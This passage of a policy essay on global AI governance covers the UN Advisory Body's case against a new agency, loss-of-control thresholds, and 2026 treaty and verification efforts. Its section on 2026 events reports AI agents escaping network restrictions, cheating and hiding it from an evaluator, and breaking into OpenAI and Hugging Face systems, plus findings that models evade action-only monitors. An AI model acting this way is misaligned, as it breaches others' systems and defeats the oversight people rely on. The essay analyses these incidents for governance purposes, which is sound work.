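FATF weakens the members' legal argument that treaty obligations would have to precede functions including monitoring, reporting, compliance and accountability. It does all of these "without recourse to treaties", in the members' own words, and they credited bodies of this kind with "effective market-based enforcement mechanisms". The Universal Periodic Review, which they had recommended as a model nine months earlier, does not depend on a treaty about reviews either, since the General Assembly created the Human Rights Council and its review by resolution.

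The history of the IAEA also complicates the argument. The agency dates from 1957, as TIME noted, but states did not sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1968. For its first decade, the agency had no general ban on the spread of nuclear weapons to verify. It inspected particular reactors and materials under agreements with the states concerned, so it already had inspectors and methods when the treaty greatly expanded its work. This shows that governments can create an inspectorate before they agree on the main rule, but not that an agency can do without any treaty, since the IAEA's founding statute is itself one.

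The best reply is that these examples all depend on cooperation. FATF's reviewers read laws and interview officials with the government's help, and the early IAEA went where states had invited it. Without a legal right, nobody could search a data centre in a country that refused entry, or demand a copy of an unreleased model. A state can grant that right by treaty, and the Security Council could in principle impose it, but some of the countries with the most advanced AI are permanent members and could veto it. The United States' absence from the Universal Periodic Review shows that a powerful state can stay away when it has accepted no firm obligation to take part.

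This reply is right about intrusive verification and penalties that would otherwise break existing trade agreements, but it does not cover the other measures on the list. Governments could review one another's AI regulators, publish the results and collect incident reports without a treaty. A developer could also agree by contract to let international inspectors in, if its home state did not object. The treaty-first argument therefore gave the members a good reason to postpone compulsory inspections, but not to leave out peer review, which they had already identified as a model and could have proposed alongside the policy dialogue.

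### What an agency might do, and who wanted one

Although they did not recommend an agency, the members sketched six functions for a possible one:

- develop and spread standards and norms for AI safety;
- monitor AI systems that could threaten international peace or cause grave breaches of human rights or humanitarian law;
- receive and investigate reports of incidents or misuse, and report serious breaches;
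- verify compliance with international obligations;
- coordinate accountability, emergency responses and remedies for harm after safety incidents;
- promote international cooperation on peaceful uses of AI.

The list includes verification but no power to punish, even though the members had introduced the agency as one that might need "enforcement powers". As described, the agency would investigate and report breaches, but someone else would have to impose the consequences. This resembles the IAEA, which depends on the Security Council for penalties.

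At least one member, the Mexican international lawyer Jimena Viveros Álvarez, wanted to go further. In *Why Should the UN "Govern AI for Humanity"* (2024), she called for a central authority, which she named a "Guardian", to monitor, verify and enforce. She wrote that any form of governance would be moot without "muscle and teeth". She argued that most existing AI agreements rely on the good will of states and technology companies, and that overlaps and contradictions among the agreements leave gaps for malicious users. She wanted verifiable safety requirements, import and export controls on unsafe models, and clear duties for companies as well as states.

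Viveros Álvarez also rejected the usual separation between civilian and military AI, because the same system can serve both purposes. The AI office proposed in the final report would focus on civilian uses. Her point strengthens the argument for a single authority but also makes such an authority harder to negotiate, since governments guard military systems most closely. She said little about how to persuade them, though she was optimistic that the agreements at the UN's September 2024 summit were a step towards an agency.

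When Gill, the technology envoy, presented the final report, he said that the world did not need an agency for now, but that this was "not saying that we would never need something like that", according to ABC News' *UN experts urge United Nations to lay foundations for global governance*.

Carme Artigas, the co-chair, was more sceptical. In an interview at a business conference in November 2024, she said that many treaties and organisations already shaped how countries should approach AI, and that a new body would require a huge reorganisation. Her examples, quoted in Burleigh (2024), *This United Nations AI official explains why she doesn't want an international ...*, were the Geneva Convention for AI in defence and WIPO for intellectual property. Artigas was right that existing law applies to AI, and a new agency could waste years duplicating existing work. But her examples don't show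 that anyone checks compliance with that law. The Geneva Conventions bind armies that use AI to choose targets, yet no standing international inspectorate examines those systems before they are used.

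## When should the question be reopened, and what has happened since 2024?

Paragraphs 205 to 208 of the Advisory Body's final report describe three developments that might justify starting work on a global mechanism to enforce rules on AI. There is now a fair argument that one of them, the prospect of AI systems that people cannot control, has arisen, but no organisation is responsible for deciding whether it has.

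### Three possible thresholds

The UN AI Advisory Body called these developments "possible thresholds":

- "the prospect of uncontrollable or uncontainable AI systems being developed";
- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace back to a person, a company or a state;
- signs that AI systems have qualities suggesting "superintelligence", which the members thought was absent from the systems of 2024.

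Some thresholds are harder to meet than others. A prospect can exist before anyone builds the system in question, so a worried government could have argued in 2024 that the world had already reached the first threshold. The untraceable systems have to be in use. The members did not define "superintelligence", so it's unclear whether a system that outdid every human mathematician but could not run a company would count. The word has also become less useful since 2024. As the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026), an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed US federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence".

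The members warned that AI is so fast, autonomous and opaque that a response might come too late if governments waited for a threat to emerge. This warning is hard to reconcile with a list of thresholds, because governments could wait for a threshold to be crossed before acting. The members' solution was a "watching brief", in which experts would look out for trouble and the proposed scientific panel could commission research on the question. They compared voluntarily sharing incidents at the policy dialogue to how governments track disease outbreaks through the World Health Organization. They also suggested that the dialogue start with risk thresholds and safety frameworks.

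The Advisory Body did not name anyone to judge whether the world had reached a threshold. It wrote that any decision to begin a formal process would "naturally" lie with member states. Only governments can make a treaty, so the decision to negotiate one is theirs. But whether people can still control a particular AI system is largely a technical question, and the Advisory Body could have asked the scientific panel to answer it.

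The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* offers a more graduated test, a scale of warning levels for loss of control that runs from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (a fundamental compromise of the means of control). Governments have not adopted it, but a scale like it would at least give them a common reference when they disagree.

### Three events of 2026

The most serious test of the thresholds so far began in May 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was training and evaluating on cybersecurity tasks bypassed network restrictions and communicated between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human directed the individual steps, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human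 Control*, a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in 2025.

The known damage was small. According to Scientific American, Hugging Face said that the intruder had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and that the company had found no changes to its public models. Hugging Face detected and contained the intruder, and the agents could be traced to OpenAI. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* cites Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves and a "rogue AI" that has escaped its servers and is evading human control, and puts this incident in the milder first category.

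But the first threshold requires only a prospect, and the evidence for that is much stronger. In its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that stopping this incident was no assurance that humans could reliably control AI agents, particularly more capable ones. The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control was or when one might happen.

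Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and neglected ordinary corporate liability. They have a point, although the panel did say that the immediate lesson was about neglected cybersecurity basics. If they are right, national courts and regulators could do much of the enforcement without a new agency. But their reading also strengthens the case for accountability, because a compliance system should catch companies that skip basic precautions.

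Two months after Hugging Face disclosed the first breach, OpenAI had another containment failure, in which a research model gained limited internet access. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. The pause shows that a developer could still stop its own models, which counts against calling them uncontrollable. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI wrote that its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The interim report had mentioned "off-switches" as a possible international measure, but OpenAI controls this system, and no international body can order the company to use it.

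The third piece of evidence is that advanced models are becoming harder to monitor, according to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests them. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the Institute reported that these models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning reveals when asked to. When researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, or closed test environments, recent models more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions. The sandboxes were weak and the models were following instructions, so the tests measured their ability to escape, not their tendency to do so. The results are more worrying alongside the Hugging Face incident, in which no human had directed the individual steps.

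### What the UN built

In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, governments agreed to create a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but no body to check or enforce compliance. The General Assembly set up the panel and the Dialogue in resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. Guterres welcomed the decision in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Welcomes General Assembly Decision to Establish New Mechanisms* (2025).

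The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. Its annual reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and cover only "the non-military domain". The panel can therefore report that a safeguard failed but cannot recommend an inspectorate, and its annual reports will exclude the military systems that governments might most want inspected. These limits have a purpose. As the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* points out, scientists need freedom from political influence to produce credible assessments, and a panel that campaigned for an agency could lose the support of governments that oppose one.

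The panel has worked fairly quickly within those limits. Its members first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. The report described much the same problem as the Advisory Body had in 2024, that policymakers need evidence, but by the time it is clear, it may be too late to act (Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes the panel's release). The panel's September brief on the Hugging Face incident made no recommendations, but it raised the possibility that keeping AI safe is now partly a "collective security" problem and not only one for companies. In the UN, collective security is mainly the responsibility of the Security Council, which held a meeting on AI two days after the brief came out.

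The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, bringing together governments, companies, academics and civil society, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026). The resolution includes accountability and human oversight only as subjects for discussion. The Dialogue cannot review a government's record or question a company that stays away. No one has to report incidents to it, although the panel found that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. New co-chairs are preparing a second meeting, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

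The United States is the main obstacle to anything stronger. It let the 2025 resolution pass without a vote, but a month later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that "we totally reject all efforts by international bodies" to assert centralised control of AI. In February 2026, 117 countries voted to appoint the panel's members, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

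China supports a central role for the UN and in 2025 proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai, but this support does not commit it to letting foreign inspectors into its data centres. The European Union backed the panel and the Dialogue, and Spain, a member state, led the negotiations on them with Costa Rica. The EU also has a binding AI law, so it would have less to change under a treaty than most. Developing countries, which negotiate at the UN as a bloc of 134, have put most of their effort into getting computing power, training and an equal say. Many also want binding rules on weapons, and the Non-Aligned Movement called for a treaty on autonomous weapons in 2026.

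### The two treaty tracks

The interim report allowed at most 36 months for negotiating norms. That period ends in December 2026, and no binding global agreement on AI exists. Governments never accepted the timetable or began general negotiations, so it would be unfair to call this a missed deadline. They did continue the two narrower efforts that the report had mentioned.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the first to sign. The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members, to enter into force. It was still not in force at the end of 2025.

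The convention relies mostly on domestic oversight. Each country that joins must have an independent body to oversee compliance, and must report periodically to a conference of the parties. Governments settle disputes through negotiation or other peaceful means. The convention has no international inspectors or penalties, and countries need not apply it to activities that protect national security. They can either apply its obligations directly to private companies or address the companies' risks by other means.

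The talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human operator's intervention, take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. In 2023 the members asked a group of experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The group agreed on the elements on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years.

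They call for a responsible human chain of command, limits on targets, duration and area, and a way to deactivate the weapon where feasible. They also include the principle that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. But the Austrian delegate complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In a working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross wanted any binding agreement to ban weapons that target people directly (ICRC, 2026).

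The convention's members met in November to decide what to do with the elements. The table compares the main proposals with the result.

| Proposal | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
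| Elmer Schialer of Peru, a committee chair | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Adopted in November 2026 | A document whose legal nature remains open | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

The figures come mostly from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes Schialer's draft. The experts will recommend in 2028 whether the document should be binding. This is some progress, since they will write a text instead of a list of elements, but it falls short of the negotiations that Guterres wanted to begin in 2026. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that others might see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*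 (2026).

A majority vote would have gone differently. On 29 October, a General Assembly committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to support a call for negotiations. 日本時事新聞 reported that the United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against and China abstained. The General Assembly could start separate talks without those five, but several of the most important military powers would probably stay out of the resulting treaty.

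Compliance checks are a long way off here. The elements include measures on responsibility and accountability, but states would apply these themselves, and Türkiye put on record that the elements create no new legal obligations. Since 2006 the convention has had a general compliance procedure of national reports, consultations between governments and a pool of experts, but this would not be enough to verify human control. An inspector could examine a drone and still not know whether a person approves each strike, because that may depend on a software setting.

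### Routes outside the UN

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign that the journalist Maria Ressa announced at the General Assembly in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". As of early December, governments had not reached an agreement. Ressa and another signatory, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, now co-chair the UN panel. They called for enforcement as individuals but cannot prescribe it in the panel's reports.

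The White House has gone further than the UN on outside checks, though only with companies. Under an accord of 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may not know what some of their checks should cover until a month after the hiring deadline. The commitments are voluntary, the companies hire their own auditors, and other countries have no right to see the results.

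On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies that includes the United States and China. The compact, still only a proposal, would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The independent checks are closest to the seventh function, and probably the hardest part to get the United States to accept.

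Recent research suggests that governments could verify some kinds of AI agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the scale of AI training, track AI chips and check how their owners use them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six approaches that could back one another up, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually verify rules on development that uses thousands of advanced chips, but several of the tools still need research. Limits on computing power would also need regular revision, since developers keep finding ways to get the same performance with less. Counting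 chips would not have revealed the Hugging Face breach, because it could show that OpenAI was running a large job but not that agents in that job were breaking into another company.
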